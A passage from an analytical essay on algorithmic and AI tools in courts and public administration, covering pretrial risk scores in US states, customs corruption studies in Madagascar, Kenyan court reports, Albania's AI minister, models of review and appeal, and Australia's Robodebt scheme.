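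The narrower claim that AI mainly amplifies an institution's existing capacity can become impossible to disprove. Whenever AI supplies something, a defender can reply that the institution must have had the underlying capacity all along. A fairer test would compare courts. Well-staffed courts should gain most from AI if the claim is right, while the courts with the fewest staff should gain most if AI fills gaps instead.

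The Pakistani results do not yet settle this. The estimated rise in resolved cases stayed positive when Mehmood and colleagues left out any one region, so no single region explains it. The rise appeared larger for criminal than for civil cases, but the criminal estimate was much less precise. Targeted training raised use in every province, by about 67 logins per judge in Punjab and 121 in much poorer Balochistan. This might suggest that judges with less support use the tool more, but the Balochistan figure comes from 68 judges and has a very wide margin of error. Logins also measure how often judges use the tool, not how many cases they resolve.

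The comparisons the researchers planned in advance cover judges' age and experience with technology, the province, and the type of case, but not backlogs or staffing. The yearbooks that supplied the case counts also list vacant posts in each district, so the researchers could check whether courts with more vacancies gained more or less.

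## The same kind of risk score under different court rules

Several American states have given judges similar risk scores under very different bail laws. Kentucky kept money bail but recommended release for most defendants. New Jersey nearly abolished money bail when it introduced its score. Illinois has ended cash bail completely, but its judges are still supposed to consider a score.

### Kentucky's 2011 law

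Kentucky judges usually decide bail by phone. A court employee interviews the arrested person, fills in a checklist and calls a judge within 24 hours. At the time of the 2011 law, the checklist gave each person 0 to 24 points, mostly for criminal history, but the judge heard only whether the risk was low, moderate or high. Neither the defendant nor a prosecutor took part in the call, and the judge decided within minutes.

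The law took effect in June 2011. It required judges to use the score and recommended release without money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Stevenson (2018) studied the law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, using more than a million Kentucky cases. Judges considerably changed how they set bail, but only slightly more defendants were released before trial. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Judges in some counties responded much more than judges in others.

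Money bail helps explain how judges could change their orders a lot while the number of people released changed only a little. Suppose judges stop asking for money from 15 more of every 100 defendants. If 12 of those 15 would have paid anyway, only three more people are released.

Kentucky replaced its scoring method in 2013 but kept money bail. In the late 2010s, money bail still applied to nearly 60% of cases, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*. *Justice on a Budget*, a more recent law journal article about Kentucky's $5,000 cap on charitable bail, describes detention there as depending more on money than on risk.

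### Who takes the blame for a bad release

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) separates the effect of Kentucky's recommendation from the effect of its score. Pretrial staff calculated risk the same way from March 2011 to June 2013, and judges could hear the risk level throughout. If judges cared only about how risky a defendant was, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions.

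Albright compared about 131,000 decisions. Defendants with 13 points counted as moderate risk and received the lenient recommendation, while those with 14 counted as high risk and received none. To estimate the recommendation's effect, Albright took the gap in lenient decisions between cases on either side of this cutoff after June 2011 and subtracted the gap that existed before. The recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 40% for cases near the cutoff, according to the paper's November 2024 version.

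Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame. The public sees when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. In a simple form of Albright's model, let *p* be the chance that a defendant will offend or miss court if released without bail, *M* the damage to the judge's reputation if that happens, and *B* the expected cost to the judge of requiring money. The judge requires money when

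*p* > *B*/*M*.

If *B* is 2 and *M* is 10, the threshold is 20%. If following an official recommendation halves the blame, *M* falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 40%. A defendant with a 30% risk is now released without paying, although nobody's estimate of the risk has changed. This threshold depends on harm to the judge, unlike the earlier bail threshold, which weighed harm to defendants against harm to victims.

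A harsh recommendation can have the opposite effect. Albright mentions Milwaukee's district attorney, who faced calls for removal after a man freed on low bail killed six people. Critics objected partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. Judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature or to avoid giving a reason. The law also made using the score compulsory, and the court data do not record what the employee told the judge on each call. Some judges may have begun paying attention to the risk level only in June 2011. If so, part of the effect came from the prediction.

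Judges who handled more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often, so the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with the same score grew. Albright suggests that these judges felt the recommendation gave them less political protection.

The legislature also had to choose a cutoff. Before the law, judges released 32% of defendants without requiring money, but the new recommendation to do so covered 90%. A cutoff of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched existing practice.

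### What New Jersey changed in 2017

In 2017, New Jersey changed most of the process around its score as well. Anderson, Redcross and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, list five main changes, all of which took effect on 1 January 2017:

- Courts almost stopped using money bail. Judges set it as a first condition of release only three times that year.
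- Judges began to receive scores from the Public Safety Assessment, the tool also used in Dane County, with a recommendation from a formula specific to New Jersey.
- Judges could jail most kinds of defendant without bail if a prosecutor asked and a hearing justified it. Previously, a judge who wanted to hold someone usually had to set bail too high to pay.
- Court staff began supervising many released defendants, with conditions ranging from a monthly phone call to a GPS device.
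- Courts had to decide on release within 48 hours of jailing someone, unless the prosecutor sought detention, and prosecutors faced deadlines for bringing jailed defendants to trial.

Police also began using the score at arrest to help decide whether to send a person home with a court date or seek a warrant, which means jail until the first hearing.

Anderson and colleagues at the research organisation MDRC compared the results with a forecast based on earlier trends. Judges released a larger share of defendants without conditions, and defendants spent less time in jail in the month after arrest. The number who spent ten days or more in jail fell by a third, according to Law360's *NJ Bail Reform Sees Strides Despite Growing Pains*. Arnold Ventures, which developed the score, paid for the evaluation.

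Some of these gains did not depend on a risk score. The average wait for a first hearing fell from 5.7 days to 1.2, partly because public defenders agreed to represent every defendant at that hearing before checking income. Arrests fell by 12.5%, mostly for the least serious charges, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ bail reform showing early signs of success, report finds*. Anderson and colleagues note that requesting a warrant took police more time than before, which may have discouraged some arrests.

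Ending money bail also let New Jersey judges release someone without considering whether that person could pay. On one day in October 2012, 12% of the people in the state's county jails were there because they had not paid bail of $2,500 or less. From 2020 to 2024, the share in the same annual count never exceeded 1.2%. In Kentucky, a judge could lower someone's bail because of a risk score, but that person could still stay in jail if they couldn't pay the lower amount.

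But nearly half of the fall in the jail population came before the reform took effect. According to the New Jersey Judiciary's *Initial Release Decisions for Criminal Justice Reform Eligible Defendants*, jails held 9,235 people awaiting trial at the end of 2015, 7,271 at the end of 2016 and 4,997 in mid-2019. Officials may have changed their habits in anticipation of the new law, but most judges were not yet using the score, so it cannot explain much of the early decline.

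### When cases take longer

By mid-2025, the number of people awaiting trial in New Jersey's jails had risen to 6,661, a third more than in 2019 and only about 8% below the level just before the reform. The New Jersey Judiciary attributes the rise to the backlog left by the suspension of jury trials during the pandemic. Judicial vacancies also grew, from 25 at the start of 2017 to 66 at the start of 2023. Of the defendants charged in 2017, 78% had their cases resolved by the end of October the next year, compared with 47% of those charged in 2023.

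Longer cases increase the jail population even if judges detain the same people. If judges jail 20 people a day and each stays 250 days, the jails hold 5,000. If each stay grows to 330 days, they hold 6,600. A better risk score could reverse this increase only if judges used it to jail fewer people.

Delay also affects the figures for released defendants. The judiciary follows each defendant until the case ends or 31 October of the following year, whichever comes first, so a slower case gives a defendant more time to be charged again. The table combines the judiciary's recent figures with earlier ones from Law360's *Is Criminal Justice Reform Working in NJ*. Indictable charges are roughly equivalent to felonies.

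| Year of arrest | Court appearance rate | Charged with a new indictable offence |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 92.7% | 12.7% |
| 2017 | 89.4% | 13.7% |
| 2021 | Above 90% | 20.7% |
| 2023 | Above 90% | 17.6% |

The rise in new charges after 2017 is weak evidence that judges made worse decisions, because courts had also begun deleting more records of minor cases. People in those cases were less likely to be arrested again, so removing them raised the rate of new charges among the remaining defendants. Phone and video hearings improved court attendance. About 1% of defendants arrested in 2023 faced a new charge for one of the most serious crimes or a gun offence while on release.

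The judiciary considers the score accurate because people with higher scores are charged with new crimes more often. Among released defendants arrested in 2023, 10.9% of those with the lowest score for new crimes faced a new charge, compared with 66.2% of those with the highest. These figures show that the score ranks people by risk, but they don't measure whether it improved judges' decisions.

### Prosecutors decide which cases judges can detain

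A New Jersey judge can jail a defendant before trial only if the prosecutor files a motion. Without one, the judge must release even a defendant with the highest risk score, though with conditions. The New Jersey Judiciary confirmed in 2026 that this still holds, although a 2022 amendment requires court staff to recommend against releasing people accused of certain gun offences.

Prosecutors use this power very differently, even in counties with the same risk score and state law. In the first half of 2025, they sought detention for 80% of defendants arrested on warrants in Atlantic County and 22% in Passaic County. Part of the gap may reflect differences in the cases, because Atlantic issues warrants for a smaller share of defendants, perhaps only the more serious ones. But prosecutors still sought detention for 28% of everyone charged in Atlantic, compared with 12% in Passaic.

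Illinois gives prosecutors a similar role. Its Pretrial Fairness Act, which took effect on 18 September 2023, ended cash bail and restricted detention (Griffin, 2024, *The PFA at One Year*). To jail someone before trial, the state must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant is dangerous or likely to flee, and that no milder condition would be enough.

Judges in Illinois are supposed to consider a risk score, but in Chicago it appears to have little effect on their decisions. The Coalition to End Money Bond (2026), an advocacy group, sent observers to detention hearings at the city's main criminal courthouse. About 30% of the defendants had low scores, which indicate release with limited conditions. Judges ordered jail or electronic monitoring for 80% of them.

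Prosecutors had already picked these defendants out as people to detain, so they were not typical low-risk defendants. A judge may also have had good reasons to worry about someone with a short criminal record and a very serious charge. But prosecutors did not always choose case by case. The Coalition to End Money Bond criticises a policy of seeking detention for certain charges regardless of the defendant's background or the facts of the arrest. Under such a policy, the score cannot affect who faces a detention hearing.

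### Illinois after cash bail

Hancock (2024) reported in *A year after end of cash bail* that jail populations in Illinois fell in the first year after the change. Researchers at Loyola University Chicago found that the share of defendants missing court fell from 17% to 15%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Illinois experiment eliminating cash bail hasn’t shown crime spike one year in*. On another measure, the share rose from 28% to 31% among people charged with felonies for which judges can no longer order detention, according to the Daily Herald. David Olson, one of the researchers, called the changes minimal.

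Reported crime was 11% lower in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2023. Olson did not attribute the drop to the law, because crime was falling across the country and might have fallen further in Illinois if cash bail had remained.

The early fall in the jail population did not last everywhere. The population of Cook County Jail, which serves Chicago, fell by about 14% after the law took effect but has since risen above its earlier level, according to The Chicago Reporter's *Illinois Ended Cash Bail*. The Loyola Center for Criminal Justice's *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA*, which draws on interviews with people who work in the courts, gives a possible reason for rising admissions in the state. The strict standard of proof applies to the first decision to detain someone, but judges can jail people much more easily for breaking the conditions of their release.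 A defendant with a low score can be released at the first hearing and then jailed for missing the next one.

Detention rates also still differ among Illinois counties, although all of them operate under the same law. WGLT (2026), a public radio station, reported in April on preliminary Loyola findings that McLean County detains defendants at higher rates than most counties in the state.

### Could the score itself have helped?

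None of these reforms shows what a score does by itself. New Jersey changed its score, hearings, supervision and money bail on the same day, so a before-and-after comparison measures only their combined effect. Comparing states does not solve the problem either, since differences between New Jersey's and Kentucky's results could come from their rules, but also from their crime rates, their judges or the wider effort that produced New Jersey's reform.

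The best argument for the score is that it made the other changes possible. Legislators may have been more willing to give up money bail because they had another way to sort defendants, and a recommendation to release low-risk people requires some measure of risk. The score could also have given New Jersey's judges the protection from blame that Albright describes.

Mecklenburg County in North Carolina provides some support. It adopted the same score in 2014, trained its judges and changed related policies, but did not abolish money bail. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* reports that MDRC studied more than 60,000 cases there and found that more people were released on a promise to return to court, with no increase in missed court dates or new crime.

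If a court releases more people without worse outcomes, a risk score may have helped judges find safe people to release, or money bail may have been keeping safe people in jail because they were poor. Suppose a court used to release 70 of 100 defendants, and 15% of them missed court. It now releases 80, and the rate is still 15%. The ten additional people were no riskier than the rest, but they may have been released because a score identified them or because the court stopped requiring $500 bail.

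Changes to bail rules can raise release rates without a new risk score. After Cook County's chief judge ordered judges in 2017 to set only bail that defendants could afford, the share of felony defendants released rose from 77% to 81%, according to the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Loyola study confirms that bail reforms increase equal justice*. Among those released, the share charged with new crimes stayed at about 17%, but the share who missed court rose from 17% to 20%.

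Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, which fits the result in Dane County. In a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) argue that the effects depend on how judges use the scores. The experience of Kentucky, New Jersey and Illinois suggests that the effects also depend on what the law allows judges to do and which cases prosecutors bring to them.

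A state could measure the effect of the score itself by keeping its new rules and withholding the score in a random sample of cases, as Dane County did under its old rules. New Jersey's court staff prepared 54,633 risk assessments in 2024. At that rate, less than two weeks would provide as many cases as the 1,891 hearings that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed.

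## Whether AI can get round corruption and weak incentives

The American judges who received risk scores may have misjudged defendants or worried about blame, but nobody suggested that they took bribes. Elsewhere, some officials do take bribes, or stay away from work because nobody checks. That could be a reason to automate their decisions, although the people who run the automated system may be no more honest.

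### Two views of a corrupt office

*Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) argues for replacing officials with software, according to the summary in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024). Anyone who needs something from an official depends on that official's will, which may be arbitrary. Software that applies one rule to everybody removes this dependence, so people should support it for the same reasons they support the rule of law. If this argument is right, the case for software gets stronger as officials get worse, and even an inaccurate program may treat people better than an official who sells permits.

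Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, has promoted AI as a way round corruption. In September 2025 he appointed Diella, an AI assistant, as minister for public procurement and promised a country "where public tenders are 100% free of corruption", according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). A program has no relatives to favour, and Rama later said that it is hard to be fair in "a country of cousins", according to the news outlet Koha.

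The opposing view is that the program is still exposed to favoritism and corruption through the people who build and operate it, because they supply its data, choose its settings and enforce its decisions. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The agency's director and deputy director are among those under house arrest, according to the Tirana Times.

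So far, Diella provides little evidence for either view. The accusations concern people at the agency, not the program's decisions, and in August 2026 Rama still planned for Diella to help evaluate tenders eventually. In *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an announcement by the Albanian government's Media and Information Agency, the economy minister describes the use of AI in procurement as a goal for the autumn of the following year.

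### When ignoring a warning pays

Suppose a customs system warns an inspector that an importer has understated the value of a shipment, and the importer offers a bribe, *b*, to let it through. Let *p* be the chance that somebody catches the inspector ignoring the warning, and *F* the penalty. An inspector who cares only about money acts on the warning if

*pF* > *b*.

If the bribe is $500 and the penalty is $2,000, the inspector does better by staying silent when the chance of being caught is below 25%. At 10%, the expected penalty is only $200. If an audit trail raises the chance to 30%, the expected penalty rises to $600 and the inspector does better by acting.

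Better information alone changes none of the three numbers. A more accurate warning may turn the inspector's suspicion into certainty, but a corrupt inspector can still take the $500. The warning does help an honest inspector who would otherwise have missed the fraud. Much of the problem in Dakar's property census was of this kind, since the officials' errors came from ignorance rather than collusion.

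A warning that stays on record may also raise *p*, because an auditor can later see that the inspector received it and cleared the shipment anyway. This works only if someone reads the records, and it works less well when more money is at stake. An importer who saves $1,000 in tax will not pay a bribe of more than $1,000, but one who saves $50,000 can offer $5,000. An inspector who faces a $2,000 penalty would gain from taking that bribe even if he were certain to be caught.

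Rewards for honesty have a similar weakness. Customs inspectors in Madagascar receive between 5% and 20% of the fines they issue. An inspector would therefore earn at most $200 from a $1,000 fine, and the importer could offer a larger bribe and still pay less than the fine.

### Better warnings in Madagascar's ports

Customs collects nearly half of Madagascar's tax revenue. In *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?*, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of giving inspectors there better information. Inspectors earn about $11,000 a year, but a senior civil servant told the researchers that some receive more than $200,000 a year in informal payments. In a survey of inspectors, 23% said their colleagues act with integrity and 6% said unethical behaviour leads to punishment.

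An importer, usually through a broker, files a declaration that states what the goods are worth. GasyNet, a public-private partnership that works for customs, gives the declaration a risk score. A risk unit within customs adds comments, and an inspector then decides whether to check only the papers or also to scan or open the containers. The inspector can raise the declared value, and with it the tax. Undervaluation is the most common fraud and one of the hardest to prove, because opening a container does not reveal what the importer paid.

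For about 6% of declarations, specialists abroad also write a detailed report on what the goods should cost. GasyNet and customs choose risky declarations for these reports, so a simple comparison with other declarations would be misleading. The researchers instead used changes in how often declarations with the same risk score, in the same port and month, received a report. They estimate that a report made inspectors 21.7 percentage points more likely to record fraud. The rate for declarations without a report was 3.2%. Tax collected rose by 5.2%, or about $441 on an average declaration, and a report costs about $250.

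The information therefore paid for itself, but inspectors used only part of it. On average, importers had declared values 37% below those in the reports, so a 5.2% rise in tax recovered only a small part of the gap. Inspectors recorded many frauds but made only small corrections, which Chalendard and colleagues describe as box-ticking.

The corrections were also smaller where there was more to gain from a bribe. When an importer had declared half the value given in the report, inspectors raised the declared value by about 22% if less than $10,000 in tax was at stake, and by about 10% if more was. They also cleared heavily undervalued shipments faster when more tax was at stake. An honest office would probably take the most care over the largest sums.

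This pattern fits the model but does not prove bribery. The stakes were not randomly assigned, and large importers may have had better paperwork or genuine discounts for bulk orders. Fear may also have influenced inspectors, since 31% said that businesses regularly threatened them.

### Comments and monitoring tags

The same study included a randomised trial on high-risk declarations between October 2018 and February 2019. Each day, GasyNet's system picked 24 declarations at random, and the risk unit had to write detailed comments on at least 18 of them. The unit was meant to give a likely price, refer to earlier shipments and tell the inspector what to check. Other randomly chosen declarations carried a tag warning the inspector that auditors would review the case afterwards.

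The main comparison covers declarations without a specialist's report, of which 992 had detailed comments, 196 had tags and 4,733 had neither. Comments made inspectors 3.1 percentage points more likely to report fraud, which roughly doubled the rate, and raised tax by about 1%. Only comments that mentioned a price, a weight or an earlier shipment had this effect. Clearance took about 27% longer. The rise in tax again seemed smaller when more money was at stake, but this result is based on few cases and disappears after correcting for the number of tests.

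The comments may have worked by informing inspectors or by making them easier to audit. A written note of the right price gives an inspector less excuse for clearing an undervalued shipment. The researchers included the tags to separate these effects, since a tag adds scrutiny but no information. Tagged shipments were more likely to go through a scanner, but inspectors found no more fraud in them and collected no more tax.

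The tags threatened no particular penalty, and few inspectors expected one, so this result is only weak evidence against the idea that raising *p* helps. If managers punish only one in ten of the inspectors they catch, a $2,000 penalty averages $200 per inspector caught. With a 30% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $60, far less than a $500 bribe. Inspectors would then have reason to do what an auditor can easily check, such as ordering a scan, and leave the tax unchanged.

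The result is still weak evidence that monitoring fails, because few declarations were tagged and those were riskier than the others at the start. The trial also followed a period of strikes and overlapped with a presidential election, so inspectors may have expected their managers to leave before anyone acted on an audit. The director general of customs lost the post after the election.

The risk unit responded much more strongly than the inspectors did. Before the trial, people in customs considered it dysfunctional, and its comments were often missing or copied from GasyNet. Its staff then learned that managers would evaluate their comments, and some feared for their jobs. Within two weeks, the unit had reorganised into three teams, each with its own head. About 69% of the detailed comments mentioned a price, compared with 25% of the others.

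People wrote those comments, but a language model could now do much of that work, and for every declaration instead of 24 a day. That would help inspectors who lack information. In the survey, only 38% of inspectors said they knew which firms were likely to cheat. More comments would do much less about inspectors who already know which firms cheat and have agreed to overlook it.

### How staff got round random assignment

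Customs agencies often have a computer assign declarations to inspectors at random, so that a broker cannot choose a friendly inspector. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this worked in Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, by looking for brokers and inspectors who were paired more often than chance would predict.

The port has about 16 inspectors, and a typical broker files 173 declarations in half a year. If these were split equally, each inspector would get about 11. An inspector might get 15 by chance, but would almost never get 40. The researchers' method also allowed for differences in how many declarations each inspector handled.

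About 10% of declarations had been assigned to inspectors in breach of the rule requiring random assignment. These declarations looked riskier than others, yet inspectors cleared them faster, reported fraud less often and made smaller corrections. The researchers estimate that without the scheme, these declarations would have brought in 26% more tax on average, and the port's total tax revenue would have been about 3% higher. In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55% of the loss.

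The researchers did not observe any bribes, but they infer that brokers paid IT staff or the port manager to send declarations to a chosen inspector. If so, brokers and staff used the computer that was supposed to prevent collusion to arrange it.

Customs managers punished inspectors, suspended the head of IT and handed the assignment to an outside organisation with its own software. The suspicious pairings then almost disappeared. This is the study's best evidence for the first view of automation, because the outside software removed a choice that people in the department had been selling.

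A few months later, the pairings returned. The outside organisation could assign only the declarations that customs sent it, and IT staff were holding some back, apparently by switching off the trigger that sent them. Customs withheld 7.2% of declarations, which went disproportionately to inspectors who had worked unusually often with the same brokers before the reform. The declarations that reached the outside organisation showed no such pattern.

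Switching off the trigger held back every declaration filed at that time, including honest ones, so the 7.2% does not measure corruption. But inspectors gave special treatment only to the withheld declarations of brokers they met unusually often, which makes a technical fault an unlikely explanation.

The new software randomly assigned every declaration it received. Nobody had to tamper with it, so an audit of its code would have found nothing wrong. The researchers discovered the problem by comparing the declarations that brokers had filed with those that the outside organisation had received. A simple program could make that comparison every day.

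### What corrupt records would teach a machine

Corruption in Toamasina also distorted the records that an AI system would learn from. Inspectors in the scheme were less likely to report fraud by their favoured brokers. A model trained on past fraud reports could therefore give those brokers' future shipments low risk scores, and the inspectors could keep favouring them without having to ignore any warnings.

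Performance figures would mislead managers too. The most corrupt inspectors collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues because they had arranged to handle the most valuable shipments. A system that recommended bonuses based on tax collected would have rewarded them.

Replacing the inspectors with a program that reads importers' documents would not remove this problem. Chalendard and colleagues note that invoices are easy to falsify and that some foreign sellers will supply a second one to show customs. The program would need evidence that the importer and the port's staff cannot easily alter, such as prices from an outside source. The agency could also have inspectors from another port check a random sample of shipments and use the results to train and test the program.

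### Performance reports for Kenyan judges

Weak incentives can also lead to neglect. In Kenya's High Courts, 22% of hearings used to end in an adjournment, which delayed the case by about three months. The court caused more than a quarter of all adjournments, for example because the judge was absent. *Making Information Actionable* (Chemin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether regular reports on adjournments would reduce them.

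Each one-page report listed the cases a court had received and resolved, the main reasons for its adjournments, and an estimate of how much faster it would clear cases if it dealt with those reasons. The analysis used ordinary statistics, not machine learning. But it needed digital records, and Kenyan courts kept their records on paper until 2015.

The researchers randomly divided 123 court stations into three groups. In the first, judges received the reports. In the second, both judges and the local court user committee received them, and the committee was supposed to discuss them at its quarterly meeting. These committees include lawyers, police, prosecutors and members of civil society. The third group received no reports. The judiciary sent one report in February 2019 and four more between August 2021 and August 2022.

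The single report had no significant effect. The repeated reports reduced the share of High Court appearances that ended in adjournment by 4.3 percentage points. The starting rate was only 6.3% because appearances include short procedural sessions as well as hearings. The lower magistrates' courts, which handle far more cases, showed no change.

Judges did not seem to achieve this by cutting corners. Appeals and dismissals did not rise significantly, and court clerks, not judges, entered the data. The gap between courts with and without reports also continued after the final report.

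The size of the effect is less certain. Chemin and colleagues attribute 3.5 of the 4.3 points to adjournments caused by the court itself. But such adjournments made up only 1.4% of appearances in the comparison courts at the start, and a rate that low cannot fall by 3.5 points. Unless the courts with reports started with a much higher rate, part of the gap must come from a later rise in the comparison courts. The reports may have done more to prevent a rise in these adjournments than to reduce them.

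### Who has to be watching

The effect was almost the same whether or not the committees saw the reports. Chemin and colleagues conclude that judges responded to being visible to their superiors, and that outside scrutiny added nothing. That is plausible, because the rate at which judges clear cases affects their promotions and transfers, and the reports came with instructions from the Chief Justice. The committees cannot promote judges, and some of their members may even prefer delay, since Chemin, Di Maro and Kimalu (2024), in *Data science for justice*, mention lawyers who are paid for each court appearance.

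But an earlier version of the research reached the opposite conclusion. *Data Science for Justice* (Chemin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that the single 2019 report worked only when the committees received it too. When they did, adjournments fell by 20% and cases were 22% shorter. The fall was mainly in adjournments caused by lawyers, parties and witnesses, so the researchers concluded that judges' effort was not the main obstacle. The 2024 brief describes a short-lived fall in both groups after the same report, and the 2026 paper finds no significant fall.

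The three accounts of one mailing differ, so the Kenyan experiment cannot establish whether outside accountability helps. The evidence that repeated reports work is stronger because it comes from four mailings over a longer period.

The model could explain why scrutiny may have worked better on Kenyan judges than on inspectors in Madagascar. A judge who skips a hearing gains a free day, which is worth much less than a share of the tax on a valuable shipment. The judge also risks losing a promotion, while the inspectors expected no punishment. With a small *b* and a real *F*, even a modest rise in *p* can change behavior. The countries and jobs differ in many other ways, though, and neither study tested this explanation.

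### Which failures a machine can reduce

A machine is most useful against neglect and small-scale corruption that persist because nobody checks. It can check every file, count every absence and flag a broker who keeps meeting the same inspector. At little cost, this raises the chance of being caught. A machine can also remove a choice that an official could take bribes for, as the outside software did for the declarations it received.

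But removing one official's discretion can make another's more valuable. Toamasina's larger brokers file about 8,000 declarations in half a year, or about 500 for each inspector. Suppose importers would pay $100 for a favour on 5% of them. One inspector could collect $2,500 in bribes from 25 declarations, while a technician who controls the system could collect $40,000 from 400. A penalty that deters the inspector may be far too small to deter the technician. An agency that automates a decision therefore needs to watch a few technical staff more closely than it watched its inspectors, and nobody who can edit the logs should be responsible for checking them.

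AI relies on the administration to punish the corruption it detects. Software can report that a technician switched off a trigger, but managers have to suspend the technician, and they may not if they are afraid to or share in the money. Madagascar's managers did act, with support from the finance ministry, despite strikes and personal threats, according to the World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs*. The same article warns that pressure to report more fraud can lead inspectors to target importers without political connections. Software that measures performance by the number of fraud reports would record this as an improvement.

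The evidence from Madagascar therefore supports automating particular steps, such as assigning cases, even in a corrupt office. It gives little support to the idea that corruption is itself a reason to automate everything. If the director, the IT staff and the auditors all belong to the scheme, a new system leaves *F* at zero, and no increase in *p* will make honesty worthwhile.

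## How review and appeal catch errors or leave them standing

An office that takes bribes or neglects its work has little reason to look for its own mistakes. The people it has wronged do, and review and appeal let them take their case to a second decision-maker. This helps only if their case reaches the second decision-maker and that decision-maker doesn't repeat the mistake.

### Two reviewers

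Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared ways of organising people who each make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a proposal succeeds only if every decision-maker in a chain approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough.

Suppose two reviewers independently assess each benefit claim, and each wrongly refuses 10% of eligible claims and wrongly accepts 20% of ineligible ones. If both must approve, 81% of eligible claims succeed (0.9 × 0.9) and 19% fail, while 4% of ineligible claims succeed (0.2 × 0.2). If either can approve, only 1% of eligible claims fail (0.1 × 0.1), but 36% of ineligible claims succeed (1 − 0.8 × 0.8).

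| Arrangement | Eligible claims refused | Ineligible claims accepted | Errors in 1,000 claims if 800 are eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 20% | 120 |
| Both must approve | 19% | 4% | 160 |
| Either may approve | 1% | 36% | 80 |

A second reviewer can therefore make decisions worse. If only 200 of the 1,000 claims were eligible, requiring both reviewers to approve a claim would produce 70 errors, while requiring only one to approve it would produce 290. The best arrangement therefore depends on how many claims are eligible as well as on which kind of error does more harm.

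More review also takes more work, a trade-off that Sah and Stiglitz examined in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988). If 800 of 1,000 claims are eligible, the second reviewer reads only the 240 claims that the first refused when either may approve, but reads the 760 that the first accepted when both must approve.

An appeal gives a refused claim a second review, but only if the claimant asks for one. When an official must confirm a fraud flag, an accusation goes ahead only if the system flags the case and the official agrees.

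These figures hold only if the reviewers err independently. If the second always copies the first, the error rates stay at 10% and 20% under both rules, so a human who always copies a machine adds no protection. Partial copying, which automation bias can cause, removes most of the benefit. If the second reviewer copies 80% of the time and judges independently otherwise, the either-may-approve rule still refuses 8.2% of eligible claims instead of 1%. Two careful reviewers who don't copy each other can still make the same error if they rely on the same wrong record.

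### How many errors appeals correct

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, and 5% wrongly go against the claimant. If a tenth of those 5,000 claimants appeal and 80% of them win, appeals correct 400 errors and leave 4,600 in place.

A perfect tribunal would correct only 100 more wrong decisions, while doubling the share of wronged people who appeal would correct 400 more. Tribunals overturn 0.4% of the agency's decisions. Like the appeal rates in Pakistan, that figure is a poor measure of the quality of the decisions, but the agency may conclude from it that it rarely makes mistakes.

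A few obstacles can stop nine out of ten wronged people from appealing. Suppose 80% of those wronged receive the notice, half of them realise that the decision is wrong, half of those can find the evidence, and half of those think an appeal is worth the cost and the wait. Only 10% would then appeal. If the notice gave reasons clear enough for 90% of its readers to spot the mistake, 18% would appeal, and corrected errors would rise from 400 to 720.

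The burden of proof determines what happens to people who don't respond to a debt notice. If they have to disprove the debt, not responding is enough to create one, whereas if the agency has to prove it, they owe nothing until it does. Delay matters most when the agency collects the money before the appeal is over, because a person who can't pay the rent in the meantime may give up or settle.

The largest gains come from applying a ruling to people who did not appeal. Suppose one faulty rule caused 3,000 of the 5,000 errors. If the agency corrects the rule and every case it affected after the first successful appeal, it fixes all 3,000. Ordinary appeals fix another 160 of the remaining 2,000, for a total of 3,160, nearly eight times as many as before.

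### How Robodebt calculated debts

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits that ran from 2015 to 2019. It used fixed rules and no machine learning. The Royal Commission that investigated it called the automation "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office had only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. The program divided this total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

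Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her employer reported A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, so the program treated her as having hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she appeared to owe A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. The department added a 10% penalty to such debts, bringing the total to A$6,435, although she owed nothing.

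Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady earnings, but many people on benefits have irregular work. Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that the method might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues at another department while they were preparing the proposal.

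### Fewer checks and more letters

For years before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the same records only to choose about 20,000 files a year for an officer to check. The officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required employers to supply details. Robodebt replaced this with an online process meant to involve staff as little as possible, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

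The department planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Officers had been checking 20,000 files a year, so the work would have taken them about 43 years. From September 2016, the system sent out 20,000 letters a week.

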